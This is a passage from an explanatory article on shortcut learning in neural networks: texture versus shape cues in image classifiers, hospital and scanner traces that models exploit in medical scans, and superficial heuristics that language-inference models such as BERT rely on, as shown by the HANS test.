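A patch nine pixels wide might hold a bit of fur or the corner of an eye. Evidence from many such patches is enough for 70% accuracy on photographs with a thousand possible labels, but it is nearly useless when the surfaces are random. Standard networks receive the whole picture but may not make much use of it. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), a review, reports that a BagNet resembled several of them, including VGG-16 and a larger ResNet, in its errors and the features it was sensitive to. This fits the simplicity bias found with planted cues, since a local pattern is probably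 easier to learn than an arrangement of parts.

Training on restyled pictures also improved performance. A network trained on both restyled pictures and photographs, then again on photographs, classified 76.7% of ImageNet correctly at the first guess, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. Using it as the basis for a system that locates objects in a scene raised the system's score from 70.7 to 75.1. The network trained only on restyled pictures classified distorted images more accurately than the ordinary network for almost every distortion except blurring. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this to its use of shape, but later research suggests that restyling may make networks more robust whether or not they rely more on shape.

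### Objections to the hybrid pictures

The texture result became one of the best-known claims about image networks, and the hybrid images became a standard test. The main criticism is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), which raises three objections to the experiment's design.

The textures also contained shapes. Geirhos and colleagues counted any pattern with the same statistics throughout as a texture, and for manufactured objects they often used pictures of many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles for the "bottle texture". A network that answers "bottle" to a car shape filled with this pattern could be responding to the shapes of the small bottles.

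The texture also covered the whole image, because style transfer fills the background as well as the object. An aeroplane with clock texture, for example, sits in a sky with clock texture. A convolutional network adds up evidence from across the image, so the texture's category has an advantage because it covers more area. Hermann and colleagues found the same kind of advantage for the larger of two shapes.

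The last objection is that people answered by clicking on icons that showed each category as a simple outline, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

The third objection probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because the icons would have had to sway a great many choices to account for a share of 95.9%. The first two are more serious, and they make it hard to take a figure like 22% at face value. But they don't explain why restyled training raised the share to 81%. Both networks were tested on the same hybrids, so the training must have changed something about how the network used the cues.

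Burgert and colleagues also object more generally to tests that set two cues against each other. Such a test shows which cue determines the network's answer, but that cue may do so because it is more conspicuous, even if it isn't the one the network needs for ordinary pictures.

### Removing one kind of information at a time

Their alternative is to take an ordinary photograph, suppress one kind of information and see how much accuracy is lost. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and altered each one in four ways:

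- To disrupt global shape, meaning the overall outline and arrangement, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. Each tile is about 75 pixels wide and can still hold a whole head or wheel.
- To disrupt local shape, meaning the parts, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid. These tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so most parts are broken up too.
- To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges.
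- To suppress colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people each saw only one version of any picture, for 0.2 seconds, and chose from a list of category names or clicked "not clear". Twelve networks classified the same pictures. The table shows some of the results as relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals.

| Viewer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
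|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3, small convolutional network | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, a vision transformer trained with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

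A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture but only 28% when the parts were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. The two ResNet-50 rows support the claim about built-in bias, because the networks differ only in training. Longer schedules, more varied alterations of the training pictures and stronger measures against overfitting raised the 28% to 62%. Not all newer networks do as well, and EfficientNet kept only 24%, about the same as MobileNetV3. Vision transformers, which compare patches across the whole picture, kept between 64% and 76%, and the one trained on captions came closest to people.

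The paper's title claims more than these numbers support. People lost 2% of their accuracy when the texture was smoothed, and the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so on this measure the network still depended on texture roughly ten times as much as people did. The alterations also differed in strength. The researchers found that a nearly identical smoothing filter left 52% of the texture in place, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape. A filter that removed more texture might have lowered the network's accuracy further. Comparing viewers within a column, where all of them saw the same alteration, is therefore safer than comparing one column with another.

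Burgert and colleagues acknowledge other problems. Shuffling creates artificial edges where the tiles meet, which may cause a network to make errors for reasons unrelated to shape. Some modern training methods blank out patches of the training pictures, so part of the newer networks' advantage may come from practice with similar damage. The photographs were also unusually clear examples, because the researchers mostly picked those that a ResNet-50 classified with the most confidence.

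### Silhouettes and scrambled outlines

A New York University study, published in the journal *iScience* in September 2026, tested what networks could do with one cue alone, which removing that cue does not show. It covered more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss newspaper report, describes how Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and networks. Some versions were solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a surface, such as fur, with no outline. In a third kind, many small copies of an object filled the picture, which kept the object's inner details but destroyed its usual outline. The second and third kinds separate surfaces from repeated objects, which were mixed in the 2018 hybrids, where a crowd of bottles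 counted as a texture.

The networks consistently did worse than people when only an object's silhouette was left. None fully reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) mentions cats that they misidentified as "crossword puzzles".

With so many networks, the result can't be a quirk of one design. But the newspaper accounts give only its direction, not its size, and, as before, a network trained on photographs may do badly on silhouettes partly because they are unfamiliar.

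*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) gives an idea of how large the difference between people and networks is. It tested both on computer models of objects covered with the textures of other objects. When only the outer contour showed the object's shape, people named the shape correctly in 87% of trials, while five top-performing networks averaged 35%. The tasks differed, because people were told which cue to use while the networks gave their usual output. But counting the networks' texture answers as correct too would raise their score only to about 61%.

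The same figures show that the shape share is a poor guide to how well networks recognise shapes. The networks gave the shape's label in 35% of trials and the texture's in 27%, so their shape share was about 56%. By the 2018 measure they slightly favoured shape, but they still recognised it poorly.

Even when a network recognises a silhouette, it may be using small stretches of the edge. *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues added tiny serrations to the edges of silhouettes that networks had classified correctly. This changed every short piece of contour but left the overall form intact. The networks' accuracy fell below chance, while people were unaffected.

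*MindSet* (2024), a set of psychological tests for networks, includes "Frankenstein" silhouettes, made by rearranging an object's parts into a single new figure. This keeps most of the local contour but changes the overall shape. People did much worse on the rearranged silhouettes than on intact ones, but networks did about equally well on both. Networks trained to favour shape over texture still relied on local features, and attempts to train networks to use the global form failed. So the ResNet-50 that reached 81% on the hybrids may have learned to use contours and parts but not the whole outline.

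### Preference, dependence and ability

The three main studies seem to disagree because they measure different things. Tests with hybrid images measure which cue a viewer prefers when two conflict. Shuffling and smoothing tests measure how much a viewer depends on a cue when everything else is still there. Silhouette tests measure whether a viewer can use global shape at all.

People's results also differ across these measures. They chose shape for about 96% of the images where shape and texture conflicted, yet they kept 97% of their accuracy when the coarse shuffle destroyed the outline, because they could recognise an object from a part such as a head or a wheel. They can also identify textures to some extent. When told to name the texture in the 2026 contour experiment, people were right in 56% of trials, about twice the networks' rate.

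A ResNet-50 with standard training usually classified hybrid images by texture rather than shape. It lost a fifth of its accuracy when texture was smoothed and far more when parts were broken up. These results fit recognition by small-scale structure better than recognition by texture alone. Such structure includes fur and wrinkles, but also eyes, spokes and short stretches of contour. The hybrids could not separate surface texture from small parts and contours because their textures contained both.

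The claim of a strong, general texture bias no longer holds for current vision models. Good training makes a convolutional network much less dependent on small parts, and the performance of a network trained with captions fell about as much as people's did under every alteration in the table. The weakness with global shape has lasted longer and appeared across the 200 networks in the 2026 study. It is less clear how much this weakness varies between models. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that tests which set shape against texture are a poor guide to this, since people use both local texture and the arrangement of parts. Models that answer questions about pictures in words also have trouble with altered pictures of familiar things, as a later section describes.

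Researchers also disagree about whether more training could close the remaining gap. Kayyam (2026) argues in a position paper, *CNNs Don't See Shape*, that convolutional networks which pass information only forwards will stay biased towards texture however much data they are trained on, because the cause is their architecture. On this view, only designs that relate distant parts of a picture to one another will help. The claim about texture is hard to reconcile with the two experiments in which the same ResNet-50 design behaved very differently after different training. The argument is more plausible for global shape, given the failed attempts to train for it.

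People easily join separate edge fragments into a long contour. Doshi (2025) found that standard networks trained to recognise objects do not, though fine-tuning could teach them to. This counts against a strict claim that forward-only networks cannot learn global shape, since they can learn at least one ingredient of it, even if training on ordinary object recognition does little to encourage this. Following a contour is still a simpler task than recognising a cat from its outline.

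### Why local cues work on photographs

In most photographs, a cat's fur, ears and outline appear together, so a network that has identified the fur gains little by also checking the outline. Local cues such as fur and ears are also spread across the object, so many of them stay visible when it is half hidden behind a fence and its outline is incomplete. An outline also changes with viewpoint and pose. A cat curled up asleep has a very different outline from a cat in mid-leap.

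Some tasks need local detail, such as telling apart dog breeds with similar outlines but different coats and faces. ImageNet has separate labels for many breeds. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) compares a standard convolutional network with one whose small filters read pixels spaced further apart, which makes it respond more to broad forms and less to fine detail. Both networks had been trained on ImageNet, and the researchers retrained only the last layer for each new set of pictures.

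| Pictures | Standard network | Shape-biased network |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 45.0% |

The shape-biased network gained two or three points on sketches and silhouettes and lost 26.5 on dogs. Sawada and colleagues also measured how similar each set of pictures stays when a filter removes its fine detail, with 1 meaning no change. Sketches scored 0.999 and dogs 0.699. A preference for shape does little harm to accuracy on pictures without fine detail, but it does a lot of harm when that detail distinguishes the classes.

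Texture differs from a background cue, such as the grass behind a cow, because it is part of the object. A cat's fur may be the core feature for telling one breed from another. Texture acts as a shortcut only when the object lacks its usual surface, as in a drawing, a statue or an image of a cat with an elephant's skin.

The features a network relies on also depend on the kind of image it is trained on. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on different kinds of image and found that networks for satellite and aerial pictures relied more on texture than those for everyday photographs, which makes sense for classes such as fields and housing. Networks for medical images relied less on shape than those for everyday photographs. They also relied more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour.

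## Medical scans: reading the hospital or the machine instead of the disease

Medical scans contain traces of the hospital and the machine that produced them. Doctors do not notice many of these traces, whereas anyone can see the grass, fur and outlines in a photograph. If one hospital treats more patients with a disease than another, a neural network can use the traces as a cue for the disease.

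### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In 2017, Rajpurkar and colleagues presented CheXNet, a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested it on other X-rays from the same hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the network to find out whether it would work at other hospitals. They used 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia.

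| Hospital system | X-rays | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University | 3,807 | 1.0% |

Zech and colleagues give two likely reasons for Mount Sinai's high rate. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays also counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

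The researchers scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
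| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at NIH and at Mount Sinai each did worse at the other hospital. They also scored slightly lower at Indiana than at their own hospitals, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out chance.

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test, but within either hospital it did no better than the network trained only on that hospital's X-rays. Most of its apparent advantage came from telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the image and ranked each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the same test.

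Telling them apart was easy. A network trained to name the hospital was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. But when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty. (The regions are not fully independent, because the network's features for each one also draw on the surrounding image.)

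### How a hospital marker becomes evidence of disease

Suppose a dataset has 100 X-rays from hospital A, 30 of which show pneumonia, and 100 from hospital B, only one of which does. Each hospital puts its own marker in the corner of its X-rays. The markers have nothing to do with lungs, but A's marker appears on 30 of the 31 X-rays with pneumonia and on only 70 of the 169 without it.

A network that looks only at the marker can rank every X-ray from A above every X-ray from B. There are 31 × 169 = 5,239 ways to pair a positive X-ray with a negative one. The ranking is right for the 30 × 99 = 2,970 pairs with a positive from A and a negative from B, and wrong for the 70 pairs the other way round. The remaining 2,199 pairs are ties, which count as half:

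AUC = (2,970 + 1,099.5) ÷ 5,239 ≈ 0.78

Within either hospital, every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5.

A network can also combine the marker with what it finds in the lungs. Suppose a faint shadow is three times as common in X-rays with pneumonia as in those without. By Bayes' rule, finding the shadow multiplies the odds of pneumonia by three. At hospital A the odds rise from 30:70 to 90:70, a probability of 56%. At hospital B they rise from 1:99 to 3:99, or 3%. Both probabilities are correct for these hospitals, but a third hospital with a marker like A's would get far too many positive results if pneumonia were rare there.

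Zech and colleagues tested this mechanism by building five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
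| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks scored better at the training hospitals as the rates became more unequal, but none of this gain carried over to Indiana. Scores at Indiana seem to fall, but each is uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction, so the evidence for a drop is weaker.

### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, and these teams took their positive and negative examples from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way to find out what such networks learn.

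Their first dataset combined 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH with positive ones from an online collection of 408 pictures that volunteers had gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. The second was meant to be a fairer test, with both classes from the Valencia region of Spain. It had 96,270 negative X-rays from one hospital and 1,596 positive ones taken at several hospitals over a different period.

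| Trained on | New X-rays from the same dataset | X-rays from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and online collection | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

These figures from DeGrave and colleagues are again AUCs. Since 0.5 is guessing, the first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second about 60%. Using X-rays from a single region did not solve the problem. In the Valencia data, 58.1% of the positive X-rays and 4.7% of the negative ones were front-to-back views, which hospitals often use for patients too ill for the standard view.

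The researchers considered other explanations for the fall in performance. The networks might have been too complex, but simpler ones did no better on outside data. Patients in published figures might also have had more obvious signs of disease than ordinary patients who tested positive, but the gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

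They then used two methods to find the cues. The first, a saliency map, estimates how much each pixel contributed to the network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. The second, a generative adversarial network, uses one network to edit images while another is trained to distinguish the edited images from real ones. It learned to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. Some of its edits made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a real change in disease would, but it also often changed the side markers and the brightness at the borders.

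Neither method proves that a cue determined the answer, so the researchers edited some X-rays by hand. In one pair, they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from about one in a million to about 50%. When they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, only 4 swaps had a larger effect. The positive X-ray's probability fell slightly but stayed above 98%, so the marker was not the only cue. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in positive X-rays, also raised the estimate.

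Shortcuts like these are unlikely to have harmed many patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. The problem also affected models for CT scans. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a network whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different dataset.

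### Fingerprints of individual machines

Even machines of the same model leave different traces in their images. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied photoacoustic imaging, a newer type of scan in which laser pulses heat tissue slightly and make it give off ultrasound. The scan can show how much blood and oxygen the tissue contains. They examined four machines of one model and found differences in laser energy, background noise and the condition of the sensors. One machine had broken sensors that left streaks in its images, and another had sensors that responded slightly too early.

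Two of the machines had scanned the calves of about 300 people, roughly half of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that often affects the legs. A network identified the machine from these scans with an AUC of 1.0, while networks trained to detect the disease reached about 0.77, so the machine was far more available than the disease, in the sense used for planted cues.

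Bender and colleagues varied the correlation between machine and disease in the training data to find out when a network trained to detect the disease would use the machine as a shortcut. Networks trained on balanced data did about equally well on both machines. At a correlation of 0.25, the networks already treated the two machines differently. If each machine scans the same number of people and half of all the people are ill, a correlation of 0.25 means that 62.5% of the people scanned on one machine are ill, compared with 37.5% on the other. Imbalances of this size could easily arise in a study with several hospitals. When the correlation was perfect, the networks classified people by machine alone.

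The researchers created these imbalances. In the original data, the disease was about equally common in scans from both machines. The two machines were also slightly different versions of the same model, so some of the differences may come from the version rather than the individual machine.

### Why the traces are hard to remove

Developers can only remove a cue they know about, and such cues are easy to overlook. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error on 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues found the reason only when they looked through the images afterwards. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

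Cropping does not help much when the traces run through the whole image. Bender and colleagues cut out squares of tissue three millimetres wide, about 1% of the scan. A network could still identify the machine from these squares with an AUC of 0.98 using images at six wavelengths of light, and 0.74 using only one.

Before these tests, the researchers had filtered out noise, filled in the readings of broken sensors and aligned the images. These corrections removed most of the visible differences. The measured statistical dependence between the images and the machine fell from 0.440 to 0.189, but the dependence between the images and the disease was only 0.043.

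Training also rewards the cue, since it improves accuracy at the hospitals that supply the data, as the experiment with unequal pneumonia rates showed.

The networks may be sensitive to such traces before they train on any scans. Zech's and DeGrave's teams both started from networks already trained on ImageNet. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Shortcuts* that general image encoders, which turn pictures into features for other programs to use, register how a photograph was taken and processed. This information can help predict the subject because photographers choose lenses and settings to suit it, such as long lenses for football and fast shutter speeds for birds.

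Sina's *你的相机型号，正在悄悄告诉AI你拍的是什么* (2026), a Chinese summary of the paper, describes an experiment in which researchers assigned one of 22 settings for JPEG, a common format for compressed photographs, to each class in ImageNet. They varied how many of the class's pictures used its setting. As the link between class and setting grew stronger, the network's features contained more information about the compression, and also about the camera brand and aperture, which the researchers had not manipulated. A weak link hardly affected accuracy on ordinary pictures, but a strong one lowered it. Accuracy rose on test pictures with the same compression pattern as the training set, as would be expected if the network used compression as a shortcut.

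These experiments suggest that a network can become more sensitive to processing traces in general, not just to the one that predicted its training labels. They used everyday photographs, so they do not show how much the starting network contributes to errors on medical scans.

### Finding the cues in a dataset

A developer can also look for possible shortcuts before training a diagnostic network. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that extends an earlier method for images, *Data AUDIT* (2023). G-AUDIT scores each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the scan, on utility and detectability. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis, and detectability is how well a network can infer the attribute from the scan.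 These scores roughly correspond to predictivity and availability. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut.

The researchers applied the tool to 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, labelled as malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
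| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The size of a picture has no medical meaning, but it can indicate the camera or clinic. The tool had resized every picture to the same dimensions, so the network must have inferred the original size from traces left after resizing. Mathias Unberath, one of the tool's developers, gave a related example in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. Pictures from a specialist cancer clinic often include a ruler, because doctors use one to track the growth of tumours, while a patient's smartphone picture would not.

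The method also works on hospital records. In data on 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. Whether staff take a measurement can depend on the hospital's routines as well as the patient's condition.

Drenkow and colleagues estimated the possible damage by planting an artificial attribute with the same utility as the real ones. In the worst case, relying on it lowered the AUC by about 0.2. This is an estimate of the risk and does not show that any particular network uses the year or the image size. A low score also does not mean that a network will work equally well for every group of patients. The tool can test only recorded attributes, so it would have found the reversed images at Mount Sinai only if the dataset listed the department or scanner.

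*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* avoids part of this limitation by testing the images directly. Its "detectives" are networks that each respond to a single property, such as sharpness. If a detective can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, that property is a possible shortcut. The tests revealed sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, a widely used COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

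### When local accuracy is enough

A network that a hospital trains on its own scans and uses only there may not need to work elsewhere. In the pneumonia study, the networks trained at a single hospital did about as well there as the one trained on scans from both hospitals. Using local disease rates is also correct, as the faint-shadow example showed. If the patients, machines and routines stay the same, a test on new local scans is a fair guide to how often the network will be right.

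But a hospital's machines rarely stay the same for long. Bender and colleagues point out that sensors wear out, and that software updates and repairs can change a machine's traces. The problem is worst when a study scans its healthy volunteers first and its patients later, because any drift in the machine then correlates with the disease. Departments within a hospital also differ. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of the portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. If the emergency department bought the same scanners as the wards, a network that relied on the scanner would overestimate the risk for emergency patients.

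High accuracy at one hospital can be misleading even if the network is used only there. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays that show the condition also show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see. It would score well on the hospital's stored X-rays but could miss patients who had not yet been treated, who most need a diagnosis.

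Other cues are accurate but give doctors little new information. DeGrave gives the example of a network that infers a patient's age from the X-ray and raises its estimate of the probability of COVID-19 for older patients because the disease is more common among them. A doctor who assumes the estimate is based only on the lungs may then count the patient's age twice.

### Outside tests and balanced data

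Testing a model at other hospitals is the most direct check for cues tied to one place, and it exposed the problem in both X-ray studies. The test needs enough cases, and Indiana had only 39. A lower score elsewhere doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, since hospitals also differ in how ill their patients are and in how they label scans.

A good score on data from other hospitals can also be misleading, because some shortcuts work at many hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to identify the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray, and these networks still had AUCs of about 0.95 or higher on outside data. If either attribute is linked to COVID-19 in both the training data and the outside data, a network can rely on it and still score well on both. The researchers conclude that recognising real disease accounted for only a minority of their COVID-19 networks' performance.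 This estimate assumes that shortcuts caused the whole drop in performance on outside data.

Balancing the data removes the reward for using a known cue. With equal pneumonia rates at both training hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on those hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana, so the local score became a good guide to performance elsewhere. But the network trained on all the unbalanced X-rays scored higher at Indiana (0.815), probably because it had several times as many examples, although the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. Bender and colleagues also warn that discarding scans to balance a small dataset can make a network's predictions less reliable. The early layers of their balanced networks still carried information about the machine, which could matter if someone reused those layers for another task.

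Balancing is impossible when every positive scan comes from one source and every negative scan from another, as in the early COVID-19 datasets. Worst-group training also fails, because two of the four groups it needs are empty. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing training scans the same way as the scans the network will later receive. They also suggest training networks to rate how severe the signs of disease are, which ties the label more closely to what is visible in the lungs.

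## Judging sentences by shared words and grammar instead of meaning

The traces in medical scans were hard to find because nobody knew what to look for. In language tasks, researchers can often guess the cue in advance and write sentences where relying on it gives the wrong answer. They have done this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

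In natural language inference, a network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It answers "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. A common training set is MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), which has 392,702 labelled pairs from several genres of English. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses.

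### Three rules that usually work

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks trained on MNLI were using three heuristics. Each heuristic answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has a certain superficial relation to the premise:

- Shared words: every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, in any order.
- Contiguous subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise.
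- Complete phrase: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

| Heuristic | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Contiguous subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
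| Complete phrase | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The rules are nested, since a complete phrase is also an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run contains only shared words. In "The senator near the lawyer danced," the words "the lawyer danced" are an unbroken run but not a complete phrase, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near" and it is the senator who danced.

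### Why the training data favoured them

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs to which each rule applies. A pair supports the rule if its label is "entailment" and contradicts it otherwise.

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Contiguous subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Complete phrase | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

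A network that always followed the shared-word rule would get 261 training pairs wrong, or 0.07% of MNLI, so training does very little to discourage the rule.

Even those 261 pairs are weaker evidence against the shared-word rule than they seem. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can get these right by adding a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation, and still use the shared-word rule for everything else. Few of the 261 pairs require attention to word order. In one that does, "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

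McCoy and colleagues conjectured that any inference dataset written by crowd workers would have this problem. Having language models write the examples instead doesn't seem to remove the cues. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), three language models rewrote part of an older inference dataset. Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis, and so could not judge whether it followed from the premise, chose the right label 86% to 96% of the time.

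### A test on which the rules fail

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set that shows whether a network uses the three rules. They wrote ten sentence patterns for each rule and generated 1,000 pairs from each pattern, 30,000 in all. Each rule gives the answer "entailment" for all of its pairs, but the hypothesis follows from the premise in only half of the patterns.

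The test uses a vocabulary in which every noun makes sense with every verb. Otherwise a network could reject "The book read the student" just because books don't read. The test also uses only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in each grammatical construction it needs. A verb like "believed" can take either a person or a whole clause after it, and a network trained on only one of these uses could fail on the other because it was missing from the training data.

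The researchers trained four networks on MNLI. One ignored word order, one processed the words in sequence, and one received the grammatical structure of each sentence. The fourth was BERT, which Google had already trained on a large amount of text. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test. HANS doesn't distinguish "neutral" from "contradiction", so the researchers counted either answer as "does not follow". The table shows BERT's results, averaged over the five patterns in each group.

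| Heuristic | Hypothesis follows | Hypothesis does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 95% | 16% |
| Contiguous subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Complete phrase | 100% | 16% |

BERT accepted almost every hypothesis, so it was wrong on most of the pairs where the rules fail. The other three networks did even worse on most of those pairs. BERT's average over the whole test was about 55%, which is close to chance, but a network that guessed would get about half of each group right.

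When the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise, as with the doctors and the lawyer, BERT got 0% right. It did better on a few other patterns, scoring 39% on pairs such as the premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor". It also rejected about half of the hypotheses that repeated the clause after "if" or "unless", but it accepted every one that repeated the main clause, such as "The lawyer danced" from "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced".

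Crowd workers got 76% of HANS examples right, compared with 92% for the same kind of workers on MNLI. Three linguists got 97% on HANS. Some HANS sentences resemble ones known to mislead readers. In an earlier experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin. But the crowd workers did about as well on HANS when the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) as when it did not (77%), so the three heuristics probably do not explain their mistakes.

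BERT failed on swapped sentences even though it probably had the grammatical knowledge to handle them. Other research had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires distinguishing subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that training on MNLI did too little to make BERT use this knowledge for inference. Similarly, Kirichenko's bird networks could recognise the birds but gave them too little weight.

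### Adding counterexamples to the training data

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%. The new pairs followed the same 30 patterns as HANS but did not appear in the test. All the networks except the one that ignored word order now did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI went from 84.1% to 84.4%.

To check whether the networks had only memorised the 30 patterns, the researchers left six patterns at a time out of the added data and tested the networks on those. BERT got all the swapped sentences right even when it had seen no counterexamples of that kind, so it had learned something more general about word order.

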